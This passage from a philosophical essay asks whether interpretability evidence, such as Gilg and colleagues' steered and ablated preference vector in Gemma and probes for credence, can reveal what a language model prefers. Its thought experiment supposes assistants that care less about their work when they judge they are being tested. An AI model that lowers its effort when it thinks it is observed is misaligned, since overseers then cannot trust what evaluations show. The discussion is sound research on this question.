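Gilg and colleagues call one end of the vector "good" because Gemma tends to pick the tasks there. If they had fitted the same formula to the length of the tasks, they would have found a length vector. In Wittgenstein's terms, a high score is a symptom of a preference, not a criterion for having one. But the fitting didn't guarantee that the vector would predict choices about unfamiliar topics, change with the character Gemma plays or control what Gemma picks. A vector that only summarised the recorded choices could have failed all three tests.

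Gilg and colleagues conclude that the vector is an evaluative representation, meaning that Gemma represents tasks as more or less favourable and chooses accordingly. This would support representationalism, because one state would explain why so many choices vary together.

A dispositionalist can instead say that Gemma's preferences are its dispositions to choose, and that the vector is only a way to measure and change them. Something in the network must produce Gemma's choices, so it isn't surprising that researchers can find a direction that summarises those choices and use it to shift them either way. On this view, steering gives Gemma new preferences by giving it new dispositions.

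The result hardest to reconcile with the evaluative reading came when Gilg and colleagues removed the vector. They erased the activations' component along this direction while Gemma was choosing, and its usual pick stayed the same in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Erasing a random direction changed more choices than erasing the vector did. Steering shows that the vector can control Gemma's choices, but the removal suggests that Gemma doesn't ordinarily depend on it.

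This doesn't show that Gemma has no representation of value, because other directions may carry the same information. After removing the first vector, Gilg and colleagues could train new probes that predicted choices about familiar topics nearly as well, though these failed on new topics. The vector may still normally contribute to Gemma's choices, even if Gemma can choose without it. But if the preference is a state that normally helps to cause the choice, as functionalists say, it is probably a larger pattern, and the vector is only part of it.

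Gemma also stores some information about position before it answers. Gilg and colleagues copied the activations from the end of one prompt into a run with two unrelated tasks, and in about 31 per cent of cases Gemma switched to the position it had favoured in the original prompt. So a researcher who found a state that controlled which letter Gemma picked would still have to check whether that state concerned the task rather than just the position.

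The vector may also represent something broader than preference. Gilg and colleagues fitted it only to choices between tasks, yet true statements scored higher on it than false ones in both models, by an average of about 1.9 standard deviations in Gemma. When they told Gemma to be a compulsive liar, the gap reversed. So the vector doesn't simply detect truth, and it may track what the current character is inclined to endorse. This would also explain the results for tasks, but endorsing something isn't the same as desiring it, since people can endorse a statement while wishing it were false.

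### Could internal evidence break a tie?

We couldn't tell from choices and simplicity whether the assistant that leaves out postscripts overlooks them or has no wish to translate them. A researcher could train one probe to detect whether the assistant has registered a postscript, using other tasks in which it clearly has or hasn't. She could train a second to predict how highly it rates a finished translation, using letters with no postscripts. If the first probe finds nothing while the assistant is translating, and the second predicts a higher rating for the complete translation than for the one without the postscript, this suggests an oversight. If she then adds the missing "there is a postscript" signal and the assistant translates the postscript, the case for an oversight is much stronger. If instead the assistant had registered the postscript and rated both translations equally, it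 probably had no wish to translate it.

This experiment could also count against the reading that the assistant follows a fixed habit and has no aims. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem lets us divide any behaviour into a reward and a planner however we like. We have less freedom if we require both to correspond to real parts of the system. If the assistant computes a score for each option and changes its pick when we change only the score, it isn't following a habit that ignores scores.

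However, the researcher must assume that each probe detects the same thing in letters with postscripts as it did in training. She must also assume that a high score means "good". The activations can't rule out the reversed reading, on which the assistant wants to leave letters untranslated, because the score could measure how bad an option is, with the rest of the assistant picking the worst. We still need the principle of charity to exclude that reading, as we did when we had only the assistant's choices.

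Internal evidence could be more useful for the two assistants that make the same choices but disagree about how likely they are to be in a test. One puts the probability at 0.25 and cares equally about its work either way, while the other puts it at 0.5 and cares less about its work in a test. Both find "poem if this is a test, spreadsheet if not" exactly as good as translation, which has a utility of 0.25.

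Suppose the researcher finds a direction in the activations that tracks how likely a model takes something to be, and sets its scale using draws from urns with known numbers of red balls. She could then read off the value for "this is a test". She could also set it to one half in both assistants, which ordinary evidence can't do. For the assistant that cares equally, the offer would now be worth

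0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

as much as proofreading. The other assistant already had a credence of one half, so it would still find the offer as good as translation. Their choices would finally differ.

This works only if the scale for urns also applies to tests, and if the credence can be changed without changing how much the assistant cares about its work. The direction might measure a mixture of how likely a test is and how much the assistant cares about one, so the researcher would have to show that it behaves as a credence should. Friedman and Duede discuss a similar distinction between believing something and accepting it as a basis for action. A belief responds to evidence and stays the same when the practical stakes change, while acceptance can vary with the stakes. The researcher could therefore vary the size of the prize while keeping the evidence fixed, and see whether the value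 along the direction changes. She could also check whether the direction affects the assistant's predictions, such as whether researchers will read the conversation afterwards. Ramsey needed a theory of how belief and desire produce choices before he could measure either, and she would need a theory of what distinguishes them inside a model.

### How much to expect from looking inside

Philosophers who write about language models disagree about how useful such experiments can be. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) are the most optimistic that these models represent the world. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, they survey theories of what makes a state a representation. The proposed conditions include carrying information, helping to cause behaviour and having a structure that mirrors what is represented. They argue that states inside language models meet these conditions.

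Their main example is Othello-GPT, a model that researchers trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could read the colour of each square from its activations with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When the researchers edited the activations to change a square, the model's next moves changed to fit the altered board. This suggests that the model itself used a representation of the board, and that the probes had not just learned to work out the board from a record of the moves. The steering experiment in Gemma provides the same kind of evidence about the preference vector.

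Goldstein and Levinstein don't conclude that language models have desires, because nearly every theory of desire also requires stable dispositions to act. They find the models' behaviour in games suggestive, but consider it an open question whether models have such dispositions. So even a researcher who found a perfect representation of value inside a model would need to know whether the model's choices changed with the layout of the prompt.

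In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) hold that language models have beliefs and desires, but that studying the models' internal mechanisms can't help us discover them. They start instead from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT answers our questions. This may be a reasonable way to argue that a model has some desires. It is much less promising for telling apart the preferences of the two assistants that disagree about tests, because they make the same choices however long we watch them, whereas an intervention on their activations could make those choices differ.

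Friedman and Duede worry that probes are too crude to tell one mental state from another. One early probe for truth, trained on affirmative sentences, failed when researchers gave it negated ones. A probe that separates true statements from false ones may have learned to detect what most experts believe, since truth and expert belief coincide in nearly all the examples. Similarly, a probe for preference could learn to detect what a model's developers would approve of, if the model mostly picks tasks of that kind. Friedman and Duede recommend combining probes with demanding tests of behaviour in many different settings. Their argument is a good reason not to trust a probe's label by itself, but it doesn't rule out using internal evidence where behaviour can't settle what a system prefers.

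They count Chalmers's work on propositional interpretability (2025) among attempts to understand language models by attributing ordinary attitudes to them, such as beliefs and desires. These are attitudes towards propositions, as when someone wants it to be true that the whole letter is in French. The preference vector gives only a number for each task. If Gemma gives a high score to a poem about cheese, it may want to write a poem, to write about cheese or to please the user, and the score would be the same in each case. Gilg and colleagues could tell that cheese made a difference only by changing what they told the model about cheese and comparing the resulting scores and choices.
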